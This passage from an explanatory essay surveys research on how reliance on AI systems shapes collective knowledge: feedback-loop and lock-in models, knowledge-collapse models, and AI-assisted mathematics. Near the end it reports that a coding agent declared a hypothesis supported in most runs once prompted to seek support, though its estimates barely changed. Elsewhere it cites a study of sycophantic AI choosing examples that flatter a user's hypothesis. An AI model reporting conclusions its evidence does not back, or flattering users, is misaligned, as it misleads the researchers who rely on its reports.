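| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The arrangement that saves nearly all the discoveries is the least accurate, and a majority vote, the most accurate, still loses half of them. Independent judges protect a new idea only if one favourable verdict is enough to keep it going, as when Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in South Africa while most American geologists dismissed it. Under that rule, someone has to test 527 claims instead of 145, and more than four fifths of the 527 will turn out to be false.

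If the five judges all make the same mistakes, asking all five recovers nothing that asking one would miss. Chatbots from different companies probably share some mistakes but not all, and they could share more if they learn from each other's answers. Nobody knows the real error rates, and a rejected claim can come back if someone tests it later. But the example shows how deferring can be sensible for each patient and still harm medicine as a whole.

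### Claims that anyone can check

Some claims can be settled without relying on anyone's judgement. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns polynomial maps, which move each point in space to a new position using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the entire map.

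In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. His social media post announcing it gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The counterexample is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to send one point back to three.

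A reader can check this by putting the numbers into the formulas. For example, the third coordinate of the map is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second of the three points equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as required. The mathematician Terence Tao called the whole check "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map, because about 1,300 unwanted coefficients in its determinant have to vanish.

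A day or two later, the blogger John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true before a counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open (Cook, 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). It had rejected a correct new result, as in the kidney story, but the mistake did no harm because Cook had the formulas in front of him.

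Most proofs are longer than this, but mathematicians can test them with proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle, programs that check whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Several results that AI systems found in 2026 have proofs checked this way. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed Alpöge's map in Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean on the day he announced it. Readers of a checked proof don't have to trust the model that found it, but they do have to trust the checker, and somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

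The kidney finding cannot come with such a proof. Its evidence lies in tissue samples and measurements, which a paper can only describe. Repeating the experiment takes money, equipment and skill, and even failing to reproduce the result may prove little. Hardwig quotes the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who observed that a layperson whose laboratory result contradicted established science could reasonably assume the mistake was theirs.

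Experts often judge a surprising claim without repeating the work. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a group of gravitational-wave physicists who received a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One praised its professional writing, but they all declined to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a familiar type of eccentric attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that such judgements rest on unwritten knowledge, which specialists pick up mostly by talking to each other, and that language models lack it because they learn from text. The physicists were probably right about this paper, but several of their reasons would also have counted against Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist writing about geology who correctly argued that continents drift.

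### Solving and understanding

Even when anyone can check a result, people may not understand why it is true. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they accept that AI can now solve important open problems, but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a problem is only a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. Famous problems used to be valuable because the person who solved one had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and taught to students. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers would destroy the conditions in which such ideas grow. They also worry about training, because mathematicians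 give students problems to develop their abilities, not just to get the answers.

Tao, who signed the declaration, gave an example of the slower work in his post about the Jacobian counterexample. He wrote that even after the check, the map looked like "a massive miracle". Others had since found a geometric explanation, which he worked through in simpler terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one later step.

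More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but not everyone agreed with it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. He points out that the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they have done with human ones. This will work only if enough people still learn how to interpret proofs.

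## Models of feedback between one AI system and its users

A feedback loop between an AI system and its users could in principle sustain an error indefinitely, and two recent mathematical models describe when it would. Both assume that everyone uses the AI (reach) and gives its answers some weight (deference). The question in each is whether the group still finds the truth. The models build on an older theory about people who observe each other's decisions.

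### Information cascades

An information cascade occurs when people ignore their own evidence because the choices of those before them outweigh it. Suppose doctors give public verdicts on the kidney finding one after another, and each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. If the first two reject the finding, their verdicts outweigh the impression of a third doctor who finds it convincing, so she sensibly rejects it too. The fourth doctor learns nothing from her verdict and still has only the first two to go on. A thousand doctors can end up rejecting the finding based on two impressions. If the finding was as likely to be true as false beforehand, there is about a 16% chance that both impressions were wrong.

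*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI verdict that everybody sees. If the AI is at least as reliable as one person's impression, the first person follows it, and so does everyone after. The crowd then adds no evidence of its own and never corrects the AI's mistakes, although a more reliable AI makes fewer of them. If the AI is less reliable than one person's impression, some people act on their own impressions before a cascade forms. When those impressions are right 70% of the time, the crowd overturns 62% of the AI's wrong verdicts, but also 11% of its correct ones.

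Real people deferred less than this. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so people would have done best by always following the AI. When they saw the AI's verdict after forming an impression, the average person gave it about half the weight of that impression, but more than three times the weight of one earlier participant's judgement. A minority trusted the AI more than themselves.

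A cascade is fragile if people understand it. A doctor who knows that a thousand rejections rest on two impressions should change her mind when one good new study appears, but she will not if she takes the rejections for a thousand separate judgements. The first of the two models of AI feedback is about people who make that mistake.

### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, imagine a group trying to estimate an unknown number, such as how much the kidney protein raises the risk of disease. In every round each member takes a new measurement with some random error and updates a private running average. The member's confidence in that average grows in proportion to the number of measurements. (Statisticians call this kind of confidence precision, and define it as one divided by the variance.)

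Each user then combines this private average with the AI's latest belief:

- New belief = (own confidence × own average + trust × AI's confidence × AI's belief) ÷ (own confidence + trust × AI's confidence)
- New confidence = own confidence + trust × AI's confidence

A user with a trust level of 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, and a user with a level of 0.1 counts a tenth of it. The AI updates by the same rule, using the beliefs of all its users.

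The AI's belief already includes the user's, so a user who learns from the AI can count her own evidence twice. Suppose she has taken one measurement of 10 and holds that value with confidence 1. The AI learns it, has no other evidence, and reports 10 with confidence 1. If she trusts the AI fully and assumes that it is an independent source, she now holds 10 with confidence 2, although she has still taken only one measurement. The AI then learns from her raised confidence and counts the same measurement again.

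A trust matrix records who counts whose beliefs, and by how much. For one AI and three users it looks like this, with each row showing how much that member trusts the others:

| | AI | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | a | a | a |
| User 1 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here a is the weight that the AI's training gives to each user's belief, and b is the weight that each user gives to the AI. The zeros between users mean that they do not talk to each other. Let N be the number of members, counting the AI, so that there are N − 1 users. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief approaches the truth if (N − 1) × a × b is at most 1. If it is more than 1, the probability that beliefs reach the truth is zero. They settle on some other value, and confidence in it keeps growing. (As printed, the theorem refers to the private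 averages, which always reach the truth, but the proof is about the combined beliefs.)

The threshold comes from the matrix's largest eigenvalue, r, which is the factor by which each round of passing beliefs around eventually multiplies confidence. To find r, let x be the AI's confidence and y each user's, in a pattern that keeps its proportions as it grows. One round gives the AI (N − 1)ay and each user bx, so (N − 1)ay = rx and bx = ry. Substituting the second equation into the first gives r² = (N − 1)ab. Beliefs take two rounds to travel from the AI to the users and back, so each round trip multiplies old confidence by (N − 1)ab. If that number is below 1, the effect of old evidence dies away. If it is above 1, the effect grows exponentially while fresh measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so later evidence can never catch up.

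With 100 users (N = 101) and both trust levels at 0.1, one unit of the AI's confidence adds 0.1 to each user's. The AI counts a tenth of that from each user, or 0.01, so one unit in total returns to it. This case is exactly on the threshold, and beliefs still reach the truth. In numerical runs at the threshold, Qiu and colleagues found that the group moved towards the truth but became overconfident. If both trust levels rise to 0.11, 1.21 units return, and ten round trips turn one unit into 6.7. At 0.09, 0.81 units return, and 0.12 is left after ten round trips. Qiu and colleagues describe the condition for lock-in as relatively weak, since it can be met even when 100 users and an AI discount each other almost tenfold.

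But the theorem does not give the size of the error in the group's final belief, which can be very nearly right. This belief is a weighted average of everybody's early measurements, and averaging many independent measurements cancels most of their error. With 100 users and trust levels of 0.11, the equations give a typical final error of under 3% of the error in one measurement. Somebody working alone would need more than a thousand measurements to do as well.

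Higher trust makes the final error larger, because fewer of the early rounds count. The error would also be larger if the early measurements were all off in the same direction, but the model excludes this by assuming that their errors are independent. The kidney example violates that assumption, since forty years of reviews share one mistake. The theorem does establish that the group becomes far too confident, which leaves it little reason to check its answer.

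### Simulated users and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. In every round the agents consulted an "authority" running on the same model, which received the group's opinions and gave its own. The agents discussed four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds: whether public debate had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether *Citizens United* (a Supreme Court ruling on political spending) was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. The agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and the result held across eight runs. Opinions on Ginsburg went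 from an average of about 0.5 to near 0.9.

None of these topics is scientific, and none has an agreed answer that the agents could get wrong. The prompts also contributed to the result by stating that the authority had expertise, requiring an unambiguous stance, and forbidding the agents to reply that the issue was complex. The agents received no new evidence during the simulation, so outside evidence could not have reversed the shift in their views. Qiu and colleagues say they want to add such evidence.

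Qiu and colleagues also report an earlier design that failed. Simulated users consulted an AI tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, the list collapsed into a single topic, which was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. This lock-in came from a rule that deleted the lowest-ranked statements whenever the list grew beyond 100. It disappeared when Qiu and colleagues removed the rule, and they dropped the design.

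Language-model agents may also be poor stand-ins for people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports the vulnerability its title describes, whereas people can be much less responsive. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials with 240 participants and found that their reported beliefs often did not change at all. Some of that may reflect rounding or careless use of a slider, but the pattern does not look like the smooth averaging that the lock-in model assumes.

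To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Because the logs do not show what people believed, they measured how varied the concepts in people's own messages were, concentrating on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They predicted that this variety would fall over time, and that its trend would bend downwards whenever the site switched to a new GPT version trained on newer human data.

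The first prediction had mixed results. On the main measure, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Variety also tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy ones. Light users who found the answers dull may have left, and new users may discover more uses for a chatbot over time.

The second prediction was better supported. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version switches in the data. At one of them, a different measure, of how evenly messages are spread over topics, pointed upwards instead, though not quite significantly.

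A further analysis, which followed the most active 1% of users, found small effects. Variety was lower after version switches on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, each about a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the analysis left unexplained. The drop on the main measure was about an eighth, with a p-value of 0.07.

The method behind the second prediction, a regression kink design, looks for a sudden change of slope on a known date. Most other influences on what people write, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually, so a sharp bend suggests that the version switch was the cause. But a switch can cause a bend without a feedback loop, because a new version that writes better code or is less likely to discuss religion would immediately change what people ask about. For there to be a loop, an earlier version must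 have changed people's views, the developer must have trained the new version on those changed views, and the new version must have passed them back to users. The WildChat data can show only whether messages changed when the version did. There were also only three switches to study, and people whose messages become less varied have not necessarily come to believe anything false.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

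### One AI for everyone or several specialised ones

In the second model, the harm comes from some people's evidence counting more than others', not from growing confidence. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each person gets one noisy signal about an unknown number at the start and nothing afterwards. People then follow the DeGroot rule, replacing their belief in each round with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. Under mild conditions they all end up agreeing. The best estimate they could reach is the simple average of all the original signals, and the learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief they agree on. There is usually a gap because some people have more listeners than others.

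Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI that trains on people's current beliefs. In each round, its output is a mixture of its old output and a weighted average of those beliefs, with weights that represent how much of the training data each group supplies. Everyone then gives the AI's output some weight in forming their next belief.

A small example shows what can happen. Suppose there are 200 people in a majority group and 100 in a minority, and two members of the same group are four times as likely to be in contact as two members of different groups. The majority's signals average 1 and the minority's average 0, so the best estimate is 0.67. Without AI, everyone settles on 0.75, because the majority's views circulate more. Now add an AI whose training data represent the two groups in proportion to their size. A slow AI keeps 90% of its old output in each round, and a fast one keeps 10%. The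 formulas in the paper give these final beliefs:

| Weight that people give the AI | Slow AI | Fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 5% in the majority, 80% in the minority | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The AI brings people closer to 0.67 in three of the four cases and moves them further away in the last. The fast AI soon reflects a population in which the majority's views already dominate, and the minority gives up its own evidence to follow the AI. A slow AI keeps the balanced mixture it started with for longer.

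Developers rarely know how segregated their users are or how heavily each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights would be sure to reduce the learning gap across a range of such conditions. They prove that a range of weights will work if the AI updates more slowly than a critical speed, but essentially none will if it updates faster. A fast AI can still help in many of these conditions, as it does in the top row of the table. The proof assumes a wide range of segregation, which for groups of these sizes has to include societies where contact within a group is more than forty times as likely as contact between groups.

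Nobody in this model learns anything new after the start, so a fast update can only bring in more of what people already think. This is why the result seems to contradict the idea that quick updates make AI easier to correct than Galen's books. If better evidence were arriving, a slow AI would also be slow to pass it on.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones, such as systems that each train on a single community or specialise in a single topic. Suppose the same two groups face two questions, and each group has evidence on only one. The right answer to both is 1, and people without evidence start at 0. Without AI, the final belief is 0.75 on the majority's question and 0.25 on the minority's. Now suppose each question has its own AI, trained only on the group that has the evidence. If that group gives its AI 30% weight, the other group gives it 10%, and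 each AI keeps half its old output in every round, the final beliefs rise to 0.87 and 0.54.

A single global AI cannot match that, because in the model it must use the same training weights for both questions and people must rely on it equally for both. The minority loses any influence over the final beliefs that the majority gains, so in this example the two answers always add up to 1. If the global AI brings the answer to the majority's question to 0.87, the answer to the minority's question falls to 0.13. The general theorem is that replacing the local AIs with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic, whatever the training weights.

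The theorem depends heavily on the global AI giving each group the same weight on every subject. A language model learns from everyone's writing, but if its answers about kidneys come mostly from what kidney specialists have written, it behaves more like a collection of local AIs. The theorem's model also treats people who know nothing about a question as though they believed the answer was 0, so ignorance counts as evidence against the truth. The result applies best to a system in which common opinion outweighs the views of the few people who have studied the question. A language model could treat a new finding that contradicts the textbooks this way, but it probably would not treat a settled specialist question this way.

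### How realistic the assumptions are

The lock-in model depends on people not knowing that they are in a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because users tend to see chatbots as objective third parties, and developers treat users' feedback as if the AI had not influenced it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational user grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth if they think an AI is giving them typical examples when it is choosing examples that fit their hypothesis.

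Knowing where each report came from can reduce double counting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested two small language models on chains of reports that repeated the same evidence. After ordinary training on the task, eight repetitions shifted the models' judgements by an average amount that would raise a 50% belief to roughly 73%. Training them to ignore repetition cut the shift by about 90%, and they still responded to new evidence. But the prompts stated which reports were copies. Text on the web seldom includes this information, and working out where a claim came from is a separate problem.

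The assumption about group size matters more. For fixed trust levels, (N − 1) × a × b grows with every new user, so an AI with a billion users would lock in errors even if it and its users gave each other almost no weight. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people reduce their trust as groups grow. A reader may care less about a poll of five million strangers than about a talk with five friends. If training scales down each user's weight so that the whole crowd counts as much as one fully trusted person, then a is 1/(N − 1) and the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then requires b to be greater than 1, which means people must trust the AI's belief more than their own. That might be common in questions of science, where most people have little evidence of their own, but it is a much stricter condition than a tenfold discount.

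The same formula applies to personalised AI. Qiu and colleagues argue that giving every user a personal model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But with a single user, the product of the two trust levels has to exceed 1, which is far harder than with 100 users. The small chambers would also not all settle on the same error. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models writing style rather than belief, likewise finds that personalisation can preserve diversity where a shared model reduces it. Competition between AI systems could also help preserve diversity if different kinds of people choose different systems, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns that possibility. Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future work the case of several global AIs and users who decide how much to rely on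 each.

Both models also leave out the kind of evidence that usually ends scientific disputes. Acemoglu and colleagues allow no new signals after the start and do not propose adding them as an extension. In the lock-in model, measurements continue, and the general equations let the AI take its own, but this does not move the threshold. Above the threshold, confidence in old beliefs grows exponentially, so even a decisive experiment would have almost no effect if it came late enough. People do not always reason like that. Most geologists changed their minds about continental drift because of the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, rather than averaging that evidence with half a century of doubt. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human data, work against lock-in, and they leave open which effect would be stronger. They also assume that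 people keep taking measurements however good the AI seems, an assumption that models of learning effort drop.

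## Models of lost effort and lost variety in research

In three other models, people ask an AI instead of doing some of their own research, and this can leave everyone worse off even if the AI never makes a false statement.

### Cheap answers from the middle

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents everything worth knowing about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's answer, or do nothing. A full sample is like reading a whole book, and an AI answer is like reading a two-paragraph summary. The AI's answers all fall within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, so they leave out about 42% of the curve.

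The public's picture of the subject is a smoothed curve based on the 100 most recent samples of either kind. People get a larger reward the further their sample moves this picture towards the true curve. Rare ideas therefore bring larger rewards once they have become scarce, and people can learn this from the rewards in earlier rounds. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that the current public picture covers the whole subject.

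Peterson measures the gap between the public picture and the true curve by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations the distance is 0.09 if an AI answer costs as much as a full sample, 0.22 if it costs 20% less, and 0.40 if it costs half as much. The first two figures are the basis for the paper's best-known result, that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. (For the half-price AI the paper gives a ratio of 3.2, but its own distances imply about 4.4.)

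"Further from the truth" here means that public knowledge is narrower, not that anyone in the model believes something false. The public knows the middle of the curve well. The kidney finding would be in a tail, where it is true but less and less likely to come up.

Variety recovers if people quickly notice how valuable the neglected ideas have become. It hardly falls at all if the AI's cut-off is at two standard deviations, which leaves out only about 5% of the curve. Without new generations, the public picture narrows once and then stays the same. Peterson suggests that for every hundred people who read a summary of a book, somebody should read the book and report what the summary distorted. He does not want to ban AI, but he wants chatbots to present several schools of thought on questions such as what causes inflation. He also wants developers to stop AI systems from using each other's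 output as input, which requires telling human text from AI text.

That last remedy is incomplete. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a writer can ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write the article without its help. No detector would flag the article, because only the list came from the AI. The paper adds that writers who all rely on Google's top results cause the same problem, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

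Experiments on language models suggest that a modest supply of new human material can substantially reduce the loss of variety. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a chain of very simple language models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, each learning from text that the previous one had produced. After twelve generations, only 20% of the rare words remained. When 10% of each generation's training text came fresh from the book, 49% remained, and when half did, 86% remained. Keeping all the earlier text also helped, limiting the rise in the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict human writing, to a factor of 1.3 instead of 7.7.

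Libraries and the web also keep old material, whereas the public in Peterson's model remembers only its latest samples. But his definition of knowledge collapse includes knowledge that survives in an archive that nobody thinks is worth searching.

### Better advice, less learning

Somebody has to produce the new material, and *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to people's reasons for doing so. In the model, a good decision requires both shared general knowledge, such as how kidneys work and which treatments exist, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. The two are complements, so each makes the other more valuable, and the model assumes that knowing a patient's symptoms is worth nothing without understanding the disease.

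A doctor who works hard on a difficult case gets a private signal about her patient and adds a faint public signal to what medicine knows. Almost all the benefit of the public signal goes to other people, so it does not affect how hard she decides to work. If an AI agent gives her good advice about this patient, extra effort gains her less, so she sensibly makes less of it, and her decision today may well be better. But the public signal shrinks along with her effort. General knowledge needs constant renewal, because new diseases appear and old facts go out of date, so the stock of it shrinks over the years.

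Three equations describe this:

- Chance that both kinds of knowledge are right = G(X) × G(Y)
- Y = what people know about their own case anyway + own effort + AI's precision
- 1 ÷ next period's X = 1 ÷ (X + everybody's effort) + drift

X is the precision of general knowledge and Y that of context-specific knowledge. G gives the chance that an estimate of that precision is within one unit of the truth. Drift represents the changing world. Suppose the community has size 10, people start with a precision of 1 about their own case, each unit of effort adds 1 to either kind of precision, the cost of effort is half its square, and drift is 0.25. The equations then settle at these values:

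| AI's precision | Effort (no AI = 100) | General knowledge right | Context right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 | 44 | 76% | 85% | 65% |
| 3 | 9 | 61% | 95% | 58% |
| 6 | 1 | 39% | 99% | 38% |

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a moderately accurate AI helps people, but a very accurate one leaves them worse off than no AI at all. Once the advice is nearly always right, improving it further gains little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. They prove that welfare, the value of people's decisions minus the cost of their effort, generally peaks at some level of AI accuracy, possibly zero, and falls beyond it.

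The decline in the table is gradual. A self-sustaining collapse of general knowledge occurs only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of effort. It is 1 in the table, and a collapse requires a value above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about a third.

The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when general knowledge is almost gone. If its precision halves, the effort needed to keep it from falling further drops to a quarter, and the reward for effort drops by a factor of √2. With an elasticity of 2, people then halve their effort, which is still more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, and the remaining knowledge disappears. When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with enough general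 knowledge can still keep it unless the AI's accuracy passes a critical level, beyond which every community ends up with none.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose adding noise to the AI's advice. If a community's general knowledge is close to collapse, a regulator would first suppress the advice entirely while people rebuild that knowledge, and then allow it up to a permanent cap on accuracy. Their proof that this policy is best counts only average welfare in the very long run, so it gives no weight to the people who go without good advice while it is suppressed. The cap is also risky because, in very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy under their formulas is more than four fifths of the level that destroys general knowledge. A regulator who set the cap a quarter too high would therefore cause the collapse.

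Pooling what people learn is safer, because in the model it always raises welfare. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from Acemoglu's research centre, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. But the AI accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the community's size.

The paper quickly drew replies. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object to popular summaries in which AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. They stress that collapse depends on highly elastic effort, which nobody has measured. Licences, liability and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. They add that no company has a reason to make its product worse, so a cap on accuracy would need international regulation.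 They are right about collapse, but they also suggest that if effort is inelastic, the best accuracy would be close to the highest technology allows. The original paper proves that welfare eventually falls as accuracy rises in that case too, as it does in the table.

Their other main objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did when it predicted protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of the model, where a steady flow of machine discoveries keeps general knowledge from vanishing, though more accurate advice still lowers it. But the extension holds that flow fixed while the advice improves, and in practice both would probably improve together. After the mathematical discoveries of 2026, this looks like the model's weakest point, at least in fields where results are easy to check.

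Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period, so generations never overlap. Real societies include older specialists who teach, correct and preserve what is known. Their rewards come from apprentices, dependents and reputation, so good AI advice on individual cases does not remove their reason to work. The numerical example supports her. If such specialists add 0.1 units of precision in each period, about 6% of what everyone produced together before AI, the share of right decisions in the bottom row rises from 38% to 58%. But specialists start as novices, so if AI discourages the young from learning, there will eventually be no specialists left unless training is compulsory.

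The equations also keep the AI's accuracy constant however little people learn. In Le's model, its accuracy depends on what they find out. As fewer people investigate for themselves, the AI becomes less reliable, until asking it is no better than investigating. Some people then keep investigating, so knowledge does not disappear. But this outcome is a version of Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about cultural evolution, in which easy copying spreads until a population is no better off than one that never copied. People who check what they copy, and investigate when it fails, can do better.

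### Searching a rugged landscape

A research community can lose variety even if its members never act on bad advice. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulate this with an NK landscape, partly to test Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning that AI tools could leave scientists with a single way of working. In the model, a research strategy consists of N yes-or-no choices, and how well each choice works depends on K of the others. A strategy's height on the landscape is the average contribution of its choices, and research teams try to move to higher strategies.

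Take N = 2 and K = 1. Kidney laboratories choose between an old and a new method of analysis, and between frozen and chemically preserved tissue. Each choice affects how well the other works:

| Strategy | Contribution of analysis | Contribution of tissue | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old analysis, frozen tissue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New analysis, frozen tissue | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Old analysis, preserved tissue | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
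| New analysis, preserved tissue | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A laboratory that uses the old analysis on frozen tissue is stuck on a lower peak, because changing either choice alone makes things worse, although changing both would help. If K were 0, each choice would contribute the same amount regardless of the other, and the laboratory could reach the top by changing one choice at a time.

Suppose an AI can advise on analysis but not on tissue. Modularity measures how far these two parts of the problem can be solved separately. It is the share of influences on a choice that come from the same part of the problem, including the choice itself. Here each choice depends on itself and on one choice from the other part, so modularity is 0.5. With K = 0, each choice would depend only on itself, and modularity would be 1.

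An AI that gives everyone the same advice finds the most successful laboratory and recommends its method, which here is the new analysis. Switching to it raises a laboratory with the old analysis and preserved tissue from 0.3 to 0.9. A laboratory with the old analysis and frozen tissue would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, so it rejects the advice and has wasted its time. A personalised AI recommends the change that would most help the laboratory asking. It would tell a laboratory with the new analysis and frozen tissue to return to the old analysis, which raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. Uniform advice could not help that laboratory, because it already uses the new analysis.

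The full simulation has 100 teams and 20 choices, ten of which the AI can advise on. In each round a team may copy its most successful contact, ask the AI, or try changing one choice within its own expertise, and it keeps only changes that help. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with communities that had no AI.

In the main setting, with K = 9, uniform advice left communities better off when modularity was at least 0.8 and teams did not ask too often. At 0.7 or below, it made little difference, or did harm if teams asked often. Uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average, but this was not always bad, because teams were sometimes converging on a good method. The harm came from teams settling too early on the current leader's method and spending rounds on unsuitable advice when they could have explored. Teams with expertise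 in only five choices kept small gains. Communities of teams with expertise in fifteen choices gained at first but often ended up worse off than without AI.

Randomised advice offers each team the method of a team picked at random from the top tenth. This stops everyone from copying one leader, and it slightly outperformed personalised advice when modularity was 1. But at low modularity it was useless or harmful, because a good method chosen at random is no more likely than any other to suit the team that receives it. Personalised advice helped at every level of modularity, and it preserved or slightly increased variety when teams used it sparingly. It helped more when teams spent their own effort on the choices that the AI could not advise on. Like the theorem about one global AI and several local ones, these results count against giving everyone the same answer regardless of the question's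 context.

The personalised AI in the simulation has an enormous advantage over any real adviser because it has access to each team's entire strategy and the true result of every change it considers. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but the teams could still see at once whether a change had helped, whereas real researchers may not find out for years. Personalised advice could also reinforce what a team already believes, but this model cannot represent that because its teams have no beliefs.

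Real AI systems do not necessarily give uniform advice either. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two AI agents a dataset that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Over 20 runs each, OpenAI's Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods and Anthropic's Claude Code exceeded it. Despite this variety, a prompt could make Claude Code's conclusions nearly uniform. When it was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed.

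### Which quantities anyone has measured

A model can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it operates. Finding out whether those conditions hold requires measurement, and very little has been done for these three models.

Peterson chose the 20% discount and the cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations for illustration. The real discount is probably much larger, since a chatbot answers in seconds while archival research takes weeks, but the real cut-off is probably much milder, since a chatbot will usually describe minority views if asked. These errors shift the result in opposite directions, so the figure of 2.3 is not a forecast.

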